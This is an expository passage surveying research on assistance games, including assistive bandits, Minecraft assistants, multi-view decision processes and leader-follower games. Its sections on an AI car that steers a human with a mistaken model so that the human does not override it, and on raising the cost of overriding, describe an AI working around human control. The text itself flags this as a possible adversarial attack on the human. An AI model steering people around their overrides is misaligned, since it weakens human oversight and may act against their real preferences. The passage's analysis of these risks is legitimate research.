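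A small constructed example shows why. A person and a robot are stocking an office cupboard with tea and coffee. The person buys two boxes, and then the robot buys either ten boxes of one drink or six of each. The person is equally likely to be any of three types. The first values a box of tea at 1 and a box of coffee at 0, the second values tea at 0 and coffee at 1, and the third values tea at 0.55 and coffee at 0.45.

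If everyone buys what is best at the time, the third person buys two boxes of tea, worth 1.1, because one of each is worth only 1. But the person who values only tea buys the same thing, so the robot can't tell them apart. Its best choice is ten boxes of tea, worth 7.75 on average across the two people, compared with 6 for the mixture. Those ten boxes are worth 5.5 to the third person, for a total of 6.6 including the first two boxes.

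Now suppose the third person buys one box of each. The robot can infer that only someone who likes both would do this, so it buys six of each, worth 6. The total is 7. The person gives up 0.1 on the first purchase to gain 0.5 on the second.

As in the bandit, the teacher gives up a little reward now so that the learner chooses better later, but here the lesson depends on the robot's interpretation rather than on a lucky draw. A robot that assumed people always buy what is best at the time could not make sense of someone buying one box of each. The person's way of demonstrating and the robot's way of interpreting demonstrations have to fit together, whereas Stone and Kraus's teacher has to work with whatever learner it is given. The person also has to know already how much tea and coffee are worth to them.

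## An assistant for someone who is still learning what is good

The person stocking the office cupboard knew what tea and coffee were worth, but people who want help often don't yet know what their options are worth to them. Someone rearranging a desk tries several layouts to find out which is comfortable. An assistant that took each attempt as a settled preference would draw the wrong conclusions. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how a robot could help such a person.

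The setting is a bandit with $N$ arms. Neither the person nor the robot knows the payoffs at the start, and each round has three steps.

1. The person suggests an arm $h_t$, having seen all the earlier pulls and rewards.
2. The robot pulls an arm $a_t$, which may differ from the suggestion. It has seen the earlier pulls and all the suggestions, but no rewards.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid.

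The robot therefore chooses every pull, but only the person sees the rewards. The robot learns something about the rewards from the person's suggestions, and its pulls determine which rewards the person sees. As in any bandit, a pull can be worth more than its own reward only by changing what someone remembers.

A robot that always pulls the suggested arm does exactly as well as the person would alone. The robot can never learn more about the arms than it would by seeing the rewards itself, so the team can't beat the best ordinary bandit algorithm. The robot can therefore help only by narrowing the gap between the person's performance and that algorithm's.

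### Slips and mistakes

Take first a person who already knows the best arm but sometimes slips. In every round, independently of the others, this person suggests arm $i$ with a fixed probability $f_i$, and the best arm has the highest probability, $f_*$. The robot pulls whichever arm has had the most suggestions so far. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts:

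$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}]\le\sum_{i\neq *}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{\big(\sqrt{f_*}-\sqrt{f_i}\big)^2}.$$

The robot chooses wrongly only when a worse arm has at least as many suggestions as the best one. By the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random quantities, the probability of this after $t$ rounds is at most $e^{-t(\sqrt{f_*}-\sqrt{f_i})^2}$. This bound shrinks by a constant factor every round, so its sum over all rounds is finite. Multiplying the sum by the reward lost on each wrong pull gives the result.

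With two arms and a person who is right 90 percent of the time, the denominator is 0.4. The robot then loses at most 2.5 times the difference between the arms through its mistakes, even over a million rounds. If the person is right only 60 percent of the time, the limit is about 49 times the difference. No algorithm can guarantee a fixed limit like this in an ordinary bandit, because on some problems its regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The robot can avoid this growth because the person had already learned about the arms before the game began.

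The same robot can fail badly with a person who is still learning. Chan and colleagues show this for a greedy learner, who suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far, in a bandit where one arm has a known value and the other does not. Suppose the known arm is worth 0.5 and the unknown arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The learner tries the unknown arm first. If that arm's first two pulls pay nothing, which happens with probability 0.09, its average is zero and the learner is by then suggesting the known arm. Once the robot follows that suggestion, both stay with the known arm permanently. The unknown arm's average remains zero because nobody pulls it, so the learner repeats the suggestion, and each repetition gives the robot more reason to follow it. The team then loses an average of 0.2 per round.

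Slips average out because each is independent of the last, but a learner's mistake gets repeated because it keeps the learner from seeing the evidence that would correct it. A robot that counts suggestions then wrongly treats the repetition as a sign of confidence.

### Exploring on someone else's behalf

Chan and colleagues propose a small repair for any noisily greedy learner, meaning one who suggests the arm with the highest average more often than any other. The robot reserves some rounds for exploration and follows the learner's most frequent suggestion in the rest. The reserved rounds must never run out, but they must become rarer. For example, the robot could explore in every round whose number is a perfect square, cycling through the arms. It would then explore in 100 of the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 of the first million.

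The proof has two parts. First, the robot pulls every arm infinitely often, so the person's averages approach the true means. From some point on, the person suggests the best arm more often than any other, and this lead eventually outweighs the mistaken suggestions from the early rounds. Second, exploration takes up a vanishing share of the rounds. The average regret per round therefore falls to zero, a property called consistency. This guarantee is modest because it doesn't limit how long convergence takes, and the perfect-squares schedule spends far more rounds exploring than a good bandit algorithm would.

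In this arrangement the robot explores, and the person observes the rewards and estimates each arm's mean. An exploratory pull usually gives up some reward to improve the person's estimates, as Stone and Kraus's teacher did when it demonstrated Arm 1. But their teacher knew which arm the learner should prefer, while this robot knows nothing about the arms and only makes sure that the person sees all of them. It still teaches, because if it left after a long game, a greedy person would have accurate averages for every arm and would keep choosing well.

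### A poor player who makes a good partner

Chan and colleagues found that a better learner does not always make a better teammate. Their counterexample is a very simple strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. When every reward is either 1 or 0, the person suggests the last arm again if it gave a 1, and otherwise picks one of the others at random.

On its own, this strategy is poor because the player abandons even the best arm after every failure. If two arms succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.4, the player leaves the better arm after 20% of pulls and the worse arm after 60%. In the long run, the player spends a quarter of the rounds on the worse arm and earns an average of 0.1 less per round than by always choosing the better one.

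With a robot, the team can match the best possible regret. The person suggests the arm the robot just pulled if it gave a reward, and a different arm if it didn't. The robot can therefore infer every reward from the suggestions and run any bandit algorithm, including the optimal one, without treating the suggestions as advice about which arm to pull next.

A person could communicate just as well by suggesting arm 1 after every success and arm 0 after every failure, without trying to choose well. Both codes depend on rewards having only two values. If the payoffs varied continuously, a choice to stay or shift would show only whether the reward was above or below some threshold.

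### How much the suggestions must reveal

Chan and colleagues use this to derive a general limit on the team's performance. Suppose each of the $N$ arms is equally likely to be the best, so identifying the best arm $j^*$ takes $\log N$ bits (logarithms are base 2). The robot's pull at round $t$ is in effect a guess at $j^*$ based on the suggestions so far. Let $e$ be the probability that this guess is wrong.

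Fano's inequality limits how uncertain the robot can still be if it guesses that well. Imagine someone tells the robot whether its guess was right. The answer supplies at most $H_b(e)$ bits, the entropy of an event with probability $e$. If the guess was wrong, $N-1$ arms remain, and naming the right one takes at most $\log(N-1)$ more bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most $H_b(e)+e\log(N-1)$, and the suggestions must have supplied the rest:

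$$I(j^*;h_1,\dots,h_t)\;\ge\;\log N-H_b(e)-e\log(N-1).$$

To get a simpler formula, Chan and colleagues round $H_b(e)$ up to 1 bit and $\log(N-1)$ up to $\log N$. If $f$ is an upper limit on the error rate, this leaves

$$I(j^*;h_1,\dots,h_t)\;\ge\;(1-f)\log N-1.$$

For four arms and an error rate of 10 percent, the person's suggestions must carry at least $0.9\times2-1=0.8$ bits about which arm is best. For two arms the formula gives $-f$, which is never positive and so is not a useful lower bound. The formula is loose mainly because it rounds $H_b$ up to 1 bit, when at an error rate of 10 percent $H_b$ is only 0.47 bits. Without rounding, the minimum is 1.37 bits for four arms and 0.53 for two.

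The person knows about the best arm only through the rewards, so the suggestions must carry at least this much information about the rewards too. A team can fall short because the person has seen too little or because the person passes on too little, and the robot can help only with the first. A robot that merely infers the best arm and pulls it cannot achieve logarithmic regret, because the person never has the information to pass on unless the team samples every arm often enough.

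### Simulated learners

To test these results, Chan and colleagues simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm paid 1 or 0, with a success probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They wrote five learners besides a person who already knows the best arm:

- An ε-greedy learner suggests the arm with the best average, except that one time in ten it suggests an arm at random.
- A win-stay, lose-shift learner behaves as described above.
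- A Thompson sampler suggests each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far.
- An upper-credible-limit (UCL) learner favours arms that might turn out well and adds some noise. Researchers have used this one to model human choices.
- A Gittins learner follows the optimal rule for a bandit with discounted rewards.

For each kind of learner, they trained a recurrent neural network to act as the robot. The training program had access to the simulated rewards, but the network received only its last pull and the latest suggestion.

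Over 100,000 trajectories, the robots significantly reduced the regret of all four learners that had room to improve. With a robot's help, the win-stay learner had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect training, since in theory the assisted learner can match the optimum. In the one game they show in detail, the robot's pulls were almost identical to those of a near-optimal algorithm.

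They also measured how much the suggestions in the first five rounds revealed about the best arm. Across about a dozen learners, those whose suggestions revealed more had lower regret after assistance, with a correlation of −0.82. Several of these learners were less random versions of the ε-greedy and Thompson strategies, so they are not independent cases. But within each family, the more predictable versions were generally easier to help.

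All of this assumed that the robot knew which strategy the person was using. Chan and colleagues then paired each robot with every kind of learner. The table shows the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with no assistance. Rows are robots and columns are learners.

| Robot trained for | ε-greedy learner | Win-stay learner | Thompson sampler | UCL learner | Gittins learner | Person who knows |
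|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −0.60 | 3.75 | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.43 | −0.85 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | −0.71 | −3.09 |
| A person who knows | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | 1.46 |

The robot in the last row, which assumes that people already know what they want, made things worse for every learner except UCL. The ε-greedy learner lost 3.95, more than the total regret of the best unassisted player. Only the robot trained for the ε-greedy learner helped that learner. It also helped the three other imperfect learners, so a robot can help even when its model of how someone learns is wrong. The robot trained on the Gittins learner harmed every learner except UCL, perhaps because a robot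 that practises with a nearly optimal partner never learns to correct a partner's mistakes.

A separate test suggests why the assumption is so harmful. A robot that assumed the learner already knew the best arm watched five choices and updated its beliefs about the payoffs. For three of the five learners, the updated beliefs gave the true payoffs a lower probability density than the initial beliefs had, so the robot was worse off than if it had watched nothing.

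### Who ends up knowing

In another version of the game, the robot moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person pull one. It now learns about the person's choices only by giving up its turn. The trained robots began by pulling the arms evenly, which gave the person a good estimate of each arm's reward. Then they let the person choose for a while and watched. For the remaining rounds, they pulled the arm that the person seemed to think was best. Robots that expected the person to know from the start which arm was best skipped the first phase.

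Here the robot has taken over the exploration but still relies on the person's estimates. When the person is a win-stay learner in the original game, the robot also takes over the estimation and uses the person only to detect rewards. A win-stay learner remembers only the last arm and whether it gave a reward, so even after a thousand rounds of excellent results, the person would immediately go back to losing 0.1 per round without the robot. The robot has learned a great deal from the person's suggestions, but it has directed the person without teaching them anything.

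Chan and colleagues measure only the team's regret, which doesn't distinguish this outcome from the one where the person ends up with accurate estimates. For a robot that will always be there, it makes no difference. For someone organising their own desk, it probably does, and a measure of assistance for such people would have to include how well they choose once they are alone again. (The win-stay strategy also loses much of its appeal when the person's choices take effect, as they do when the robot lets the person pull, because every shift after a failure is then a real pull.)

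### What an observer can read from choices

A good learner's rewards are hard to recover from its choices. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that no method can guarantee an average error below $\frac{1}{16\sqrt{n}}$ in estimating the value of an inferior arm that the learner is expected to pull $n$ times. Halving this limit takes four times as many pulls. A learner with low regret soon stops pulling inferior arms, so the limit falls very slowly. In the extreme case, a learner explores at random for a fixed period and then commits to one arm, and an observer can infer almost nothing about the size of the rewards from its choices.

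Often, though, an assistant doesn't need the sizes, because it only needs to know which arm is best. Guo and colleagues point out that ranking the arms is much easier than estimating their values.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes instead of what is true. They consider learners that choose at random, using a rule that sets the probability of each choice from their estimates and their uncertainty. An observer that knows these probabilities, the form of the rule and the learner's starting uncertainty can invert the rule to compute the exact differences between the learner's estimates.

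In practice the observer has to estimate the probabilities, and the calculation becomes unstable once the learner settles on one arm. Suppose the rule uses the normal distribution and the observer overestimates an arm's probability by one percentage point. The resulting estimate for that arm is off by about 0.03 of the learner's standard deviations if the true probability is 30 percent, but by about 0.27 if it is 1 percent. The observer can therefore learn most about the learner's beliefs while the learner is still undecided, which is also when those beliefs are least reliable.

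In the experiments of Chan and colleagues, the robot dealt with that unreliability by giving the person experience before relying on their choices. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar plan for a recommender system. The user learns from the items they accept, rejects an item only if another is clearly better, and never reports a reward. The system first makes recommendations until the user has accepted many of them. After that, it drops each item the first time the user rejects it.

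This preparation takes a long time. The number of interactions needed to find the best item with error probability $\delta$ grows like $\log(1/\delta)$ if the system sees the rewards. Yao and colleagues prove that it grows roughly like $1/\delta$ if the system sees only acceptances and rejections and the user has a typical willingness to explore. In their simulations with 20 items, tightening $\delta$ from 1 percent to 0.5 percent raised the average number of recommendations from 4,017 to 7,827, whereas $\log(1/\delta)$ rises by only 15 percent. With five items and a target of 1 percent, a leading algorithm that ignores the user's learning and treats each response as an independent draw missed the best item in about 4 percent of cases.

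### A robot that corrects for risk aversion

The learners so far interpret their rewards correctly, but *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a person who weighs losses more heavily than gains and overestimates small probabilities. The robot sees slightly more than the robot of Chan and colleagues, because it gets a label for each reward, such as "type 2", but not what that type is worth. It looks for values that would explain the person's choices, corrects them for the known distortion, and picks the arm with the best corrected average.

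The results were weak, even though the robot knew the exact parameters of the bias. In a 300-round game where the riskier arm was better, the biased person earned 81.98 alone and 84.12 with the robot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance ($p=0.058$). An unbiased algorithm earned 100.44. Where the safer arm was better, the robot reduced the person's earnings from 161.41 to 159.18, because the bias had been pushing the person towards the better arm. The experiment also treats risk aversion as an error. If the person really prefers steady rewards, a robot that removes this preference is no longer maximising their shared reward.

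### From one state to many

Chan and colleagues name the main limits of the assistive bandit themselves. It has one state, and all its people are simulated. Later work has gone far beyond the single state, mostly by assuming again that the person knows the goal.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) developed an assistant that helps a player build a house in the block-building game Minecraft. Only the player sees the blueprint. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work of this kind. The player and the assistant both receive a reward of 1 for each block action that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose 1 for each that takes it further away.

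Proximal policy optimisation, the training algorithm Chan and colleagues had used successfully with four arms, failed here. An assistant that doesn't know the blueprint usually places blocks wrongly at first, so early in training it mainly learned to place almost none. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the player will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions before choosing one.

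With a simulated player, this assistant built 27 percent of the house, compared with 7 percent for the best version trained with the older algorithm. The player's block actions fell from 200 to 158, and the pair finished more of the house than the player had alone.

As in the bandit, the assistant needed a realistic model of its partner. Simulated players that maximised reward finished about 80 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. A model that combined planning with imitation of recorded play finished 26 percent, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant. Real players rated that assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone. If a player broke one or two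 misplaced blocks, the assistant would infer the mistake and remove the others.

Theory has also advanced for the case where the person knows the objective. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person whose preference may change every round and an assistant who sees the person's action and then the shared reward. The two must develop a common code as they play. The paper gives efficient learning rules under which the team's average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the reward from the best fixed pair of policies. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. In its analysis, the person should change strategy rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when the person does. Other recent work on such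 games, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), also assumes that the person knows the objective.

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, by Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), models a person who really learns. The person steers a robot arm without understanding how it responds, and the arm carries out an equal blend of the person's command and its own. Tian and colleagues treat the person's changing idea of the arm as part of the state of an MDP, like the learner's memory $z$ in the basic model of advice. They fit a neural network to recordings of people learning to steer, rather than assuming a rule for how that idea changes, and the robot plans with the fitted rule.

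The robot's reward falls when the person's idea of how the arm moves is wrong and when the robot overrides a command. It therefore intervened strongly at first, exaggerating the arm's sideways drift so that people would notice it sooner. In most simulations, it stopped intervening once the person's idea was accurate. The exception was a simulated learner who ignored small discrepancies and so never quite finished learning. Ten real participants steered significantly better with this teaching than without it, although they didn't report noticing any difference.

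This robot leaves the person able to manage without it, which the win-stay learner's partner never does. But it can target its lessons only because it already knows how the arm moves, which the person is wrong about. In the assistive bandit, neither the person nor the assistant knows at the start which option is best.

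## Guiding a partner who has the wrong model of the world

The robot that Tian and colleagues built could correct a person's mistaken idea of how its arm moved. But some mistakes persist, and an assistant then has to account for them when choosing its own actions. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem. Its motivating example is a self-driving car whose human driver can override it. The car and driver share the goal of a quick and safe trip, but people tend to give too much weight to rare events, so the driver may take over when the car is driving well.

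In this setting, the better-informed agent is the leader and commits to a policy at the start. The other agent, the follower, observes this policy and chooses the best response according to its own model of the world. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The follower's model never changes, so the leader can direct the follower but can't teach it.

### A nervous driver

The numbers in this single-trip example are made up for illustration. A slow trip is worth 5, and both the human and the car know this. A fast trip is really worth 9, but the human overestimates the risk of an accident and believes it is worth −10. Overriding the car forces it to drive slowly, but the effort reduces the reward by 2, to 3.

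A naive car assumes that the human knows what the car knows, so it drives fast. The human overrides it, and the team gets 3. If the car drove slowly instead, the human would accept that and the team would get 5.

It can do slightly better still by committing to drive fast with a small probability $p$. The human has to decide whether to override before finding out which way the car will drive. To the human, leaving the car alone seems to be worth

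$$-10p+5(1-p)=5-15p,$$

and overriding is worth 3, so the human leaves the car alone if $p$ is below $2/15$. The true value of the trip is then $9p+5(1-p)=5+4p$. The car should therefore choose $p$ just under $2/15$, which is worth about 5.53. (At exactly $2/15$ the human is indifferent, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues count ties against the leader.)

If the human knew the truth, the car could always drive fast and every trip would be worth 9. Teaching could therefore add 3.47 per trip to what the best steering achieves, and 6 to what the naive car achieves. If the lesson itself reduced the reward by 10, the gains would make up for it after two trips with a naive car, but only after three with a car that steers well.

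A partial lesson would be enough. The human stops overriding a car that always drives fast once they believe a fast trip is worth more than 3, even if their estimate is still far below its true value of 9.

The result also depends on when the human decides whether to override. If they could watch how the car drove before deciding, they would override every fast trip. The car's best option would then be to drive slowly, for a reward of 5.

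The commitment also has to be visible, because a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not really a leader, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out. In that paper's similar small game, the leader's best commitment is again at the point where the follower is indifferent between its actions, which is risky if the leader has misjudged the follower. Suppose the human actually believes that a fast trip is worth −13. The limit on $p$ is then $2/18$, so a car that drives fast with a probability just under $2/15$ provokes an override and gets 3. Lowering $p$ to 0.1 gives up only 0.13 and works for any belief above −15. An earlier preprint, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), found experimentally that an AI could be a useful helper without accurate beliefs about the human's model.

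### What a wrong model can cost

A multi-view decision process extends this situation to many states and rounds. It is a tuple

$$\langle S,A,\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu_1,\mu_2,\rho,\gamma\rangle,$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of joint actions, $\rho$ a shared reward between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Agent $i$ has its own starting distribution $\sigma_i$ and its own transition probabilities $\mu_i$. Agent 1 is the leader, and its transition probabilities are the correct ones. Each agent expects a total reward of

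$$u_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\rho(s_t)\Big].$$

Both agents receive the same reward for any sequence of states, but they can expect different total rewards from the same pair of policies because they expect different states to follow.

Let $\pi_2^B(\pi_1)$ be the follower's best response to $\pi_1$, judged by $u_2$. The leader can then achieve

$$u_1^{St}(\pi_1)=u_1\big(\pi_1,\pi_2^B(\pi_1)\big).$$

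Write $\bar\pi=(\bar\pi_1,\bar\pi_2)$ for the best pair of policies according to the correct model, and $\pi_1^*$ for the leader's best commitment. Then

$$u_1(\bar\pi)\;\ge\;u_1^{St}(\pi_1^*)\;\ge\;u_1^{St}(\bar\pi_1).$$

These are the joint optimum, the best achievable value and the naive value, which for the nervous driver are 9, about 5.53 and 3. The first inequality holds because no pair of policies can beat the joint optimum, and the second because $\pi_1^*$ is the best of the leader's commitments, including the naive one.

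Dimitrakakis and colleagues also limit how much a naive leader can lose:

$$u_1^{St}(\bar\pi_1)\;\ge\;u_1(\bar\pi)-\frac{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_1$ is the sum, over next states, of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, maximized over all states and joint actions. The factor of 2 arises because the follower can overvalue its own response while undervaluing the one the leader hoped for.

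This bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.95$, the value used in the experiments, no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)=20$ in total. The bound subtracts 800 times the difference between the models, so it guarantees nothing once that difference reaches 0.025, which takes a disagreement of only 1.25 percentage points about a single transition. Two of the three NIPS referees for *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017) complained that they couldn't tell how informative the bounds were.

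A more useful version looks at what the follower does instead of what it believes. It relies on influence, which measures how far agent $i$ can change the next state's probabilities under model $j$ by changing its own action:

$$I_{i,j}(s)=\max_{a_{-i}}\;\max_{a_i,\,a_i'}\;\big\|\mu_j(\cdot\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})-\mu_j(\cdot\mid s,a_i',a_{-i})\big\|_1.$$

Here $a_{-i}$ is the other agent's action. The leader's real influence is $I_{1,1}$, and the influence that the follower thinks the leader has is $I_{1,2}$. A naive leader's loss is then at most

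$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_s\;\big\|\pi_2^B(\cdot\mid s)-\bar\pi_2(\cdot\mid s)\big\|_1\,I_{2,1}(s),$$

where $\pi_2^B$ is the response to the naive policy. A false belief costs nothing if the follower still acts as the leader hoped, and costs little if the follower's actions hardly affect the world.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues add a condition under which knowing the follower's model is sure to help. The leader preserves the follower's response to the naive policy and adapts its own actions to that response. It has the most freedom to do this when changing its policy has a large real effect that looks small to the follower. The condition doesn't cover the nervous driver, who responds to the naive policy by overriding it, so the car's actions have no effect until that response changes.

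### Disagreement that looks like conflict

Two friends want to spend a sunny day together. One thinks sun is 90 percent likely on the coast and 30 percent likely in the hills, and the other thinks the opposite. Each would rather join the other than go alone, but they argue for different places. Someone who saw only their choices might conclude that one loves the sea and the other the mountains.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that this works in general. They can rewrite any two-player stochastic game, in which each player has its own reward, as a multi-view decision process with a shared reward, in polynomial time and space. A simple construction first scales each player's reward $r_i(s,\mathbf{a})$ to lie between 0 and 1. It then makes two copies of every state, a lucky one that gives both agents a reward of 1 and an unlucky one that gives both 0. The agents agree on how likely each state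 is to come next, but disagree on how likely it is to be the lucky copy, to which agent $i$ assigns probability $r_i(s,\mathbf{a})$. Each agent therefore expects the same reward as in the original game, one step later.

So sharing a reward function guarantees very little if the agents' models can differ without limit. Without such a limit, a leader also can't always tell from behaviour whether its partner is misinformed or wants something else. The human in the car might have an accurate idea of the risk and simply hate speed. A fast trip would then be worth −10 to them, and a car that steered them into more fast trips would be acting against their interests. The formal model avoids this problem by assuming that the leader is right.

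Even a leader that has the right model of the world works around its partner's false belief instead of correcting it. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight*, a later account of this line of research, describes such steering as a form of adversarial attack by the AI on the human. In that account, the AI can make some actions harder for the human or change how much influence the human's actions seem to have.

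### Promises and the limits of planning backwards

The leader faces an ordinary MDP if the two models agree, but finding the best commitment is NP-hard if they differ. The hardness follows from the reduction, because finding the best commitment in a stochastic game is already NP-hard.

The problem is difficult partly because the follower's choice now depends on what the leader has promised to do later. Suppose the human first chooses a route to the motorway. The old road is worth 0. The tunnel is worth 6, but the human believes it is worth −6. On the motorway the human can't override the leader, and fast and slow driving have the same values as before.

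If the car's policy depends only on where it is now, it behaves the same on the motorway whichever route they took. The human therefore takes the old road, and the car then does best to drive fast, for a total of 9. Suppose the car instead commits to always driving fast after the old road, and to driving fast with a probability just under 0.6 after the tunnel. The human now expects −10 from the old road and slightly more than $-6+5-15\times0.6=-10$ from the tunnel, and so takes the tunnel. The trip's true value is about $6+5+4\times0.6=13.4$.

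So the car's best policy on the motorway depends on how it got there. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that a multi-view decision process may have no policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting point. In their counterexample too, the best policy depends on the states visited earlier.

Their own algorithm settles for an approximate solution. It starts with the last round and does the following for every state:

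1. For each action the follower could take, it finds the leader's action probabilities with the highest true value, subject to the follower preferring that action under its own model.
2. It keeps the best of these solutions.
3. It records the value of the state under each of the two models, and uses both values when it moves back to the round before.

The first step is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The nervous driver example has two such programs. The one that makes the human leave the car alone yields 5.53 and the one that makes the human override yields 3, so the algorithm picks the first.

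The resulting policy is subgame perfect, meaning that the leader never plans an action that it would change when the time came. This rules out the promise about the tunnel. Once on the motorway, the car does better by driving fast, so the algorithm plans for that, the human takes the old road, and the team gets 9 instead of 13.4. One referee objected that the algorithm has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best commitment, and this example shows that the shortfall can be large.

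### Simulated drivers and foragers

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the algorithm on intervention games. In these games, every human action except doing nothing replaces the AI's action and reduces the shared reward. Any MDP can become an intervention game if a human is allowed to override the AI.

In one simulation, a car drives along a motorway where the faster lanes have a higher risk of accidents. The human overestimates the accident probability by a factor that varied from 0 to 50. The other simulation is a version of the food-and-shelter problem on a 5 by 5 grid. The human overestimates how often moves go wrong, especially diagonal ones. Rewards ranged from −10 to 10 on the motorway and from −1 to 1 on the grid. Each run lasted 100 steps.

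In both simulations, an AI that knew the human's wrong model did considerably better than a naive AI, and also better than an AI that adopted that model. Allowing the AI to randomise helped slightly. When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive AI did even worse than the one that adopted the human's model.

The nervous driver shows how these results can arise. If overriding costs $c$, the human accepts fast driving with a probability up to $c/15$.

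| Cost of overriding | Naive car | Car that shares the human's belief | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5.53 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6.33 |
| 10 | −5 | 5 | 7.67 |
| 16 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

A car that shares the human's belief drives slowly and never provokes an override. The naive car also ends up driving slowly, but it incurs the penalty for an override. When that penalty is 16, the human no longer thinks overriding is worthwhile, and every informed car can drive fast.

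In the simulations, too, results moved closer to the joint optimum as the penalty for overriding the AI rose, except for the AI that shared the human's errors. A higher penalty helps only because the human's model is wrong and the AI's is right. If the AI had the wrong model, making the AI harder to override would remove the team's protection against its mistakes.

The evidence is limited because the humans are simulated and the AI knows exactly how they are wrong. In the motorway experiment, a single setting controls the penalties for both slow driving and overriding, so the effect of overriding alone isn't clear. One referee found the experiments cursory, and another suggested testing on real-world data.

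### Leading a partner who looks backwards

A follower can also be mistaken about what its partner will do next. Stone and colleagues study two agents that act at the same moment, round after round, and receive the same payoff. The follower assumes that the leader will repeat its last action and plays the best response to that. The leader knows this rule and all the payoffs:

| | Follower plays $b_0$ | Follower plays $b_1$ | Follower plays $b_2$ |
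|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays $a_0$ | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader plays $a_1$ | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader plays $a_2$ | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The leader and follower have been playing $a_0$ and $b_0$ for 25 a round. They could get 40, but neither gains by changing alone. If the leader jumps to $a_2$, the follower still plays $b_0$ for one round, so the team gets 0 in that round and 40 in every round after it. If the leader goes through $a_1$ first, the team gets 10, then 33, then 40 in every later round. Counting the starting round, the jump loses 55 and the gradual route loses 52 compared with getting 40 every round.

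If the leader could announce $a_2$ and the follower believed it, they would get 40 immediately. So, apart from the 15 lost in the starting round, they lose the other 37 because the leader has to show its policy through actions.

The best route changes if the follower remembers more. Suppose it expects the leader to choose at random from its last three actions. The leader then has to play $a_2$ twice before the follower moves to $b_2$, for a loss of 95. The gradual route now loses 96, so the jump is better. (Stone and colleagues give 106 for the gradual route, apparently because they count the starting round as a loss of 25 instead of 15.)

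If the follower remembers only one action, the leader never needs to repeat an action on the way to its goal, because the follower would reply the same way both times and the leader could skip the steps between them. The number of rounds before the best payoff is therefore no greater than the number of actions available to either agent. An algorithm that uses this fact found every best route in a 60 by 60 payoff table in less than 30 seconds on a 1 GHz laptop. If the follower remembers more than one action, the problem is NP-hard, and with a memory of five actions the program could handle only a 4 by 4 table in that time.

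Gradual routes are common in larger games. Of 1,000 random 3 by 3 tables, only 44 had a starting point from which going step by step was better than jumping. For 10 by 10 tables, the number was 928, although none needed a route longer than five rounds.

Stone and colleagues also consider a follower that sometimes acts at random. The leader then has to consider all the payoffs in its row, not just the one it is aiming for. In one example, once the follower acts at random 40 percent of the time, the leader should aim for a payoff of 99 instead of 100 because the row containing the 99 has a better average.

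In all these cases the follower's memory changes and its later choices improve, so this counts as teaching. But the follower learns only what its partner is doing. If the leader went back to $a_0$, a follower with a memory of one round would return to $b_0$ a round later.

### A partner who keeps adapting

Leading requires a precise model of how the follower responds. Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, give the first agent no such model. In each of $T$ episodes, each agent chooses a policy without knowing the other's choice, and afterwards sees what the other did. The first agent knows the payoffs and transitions, but it knows nothing about how its partner learns except that the partner changes gradually. The partner's policy changes by at most order $T^{-\alpha}$ between consecutive episodes.

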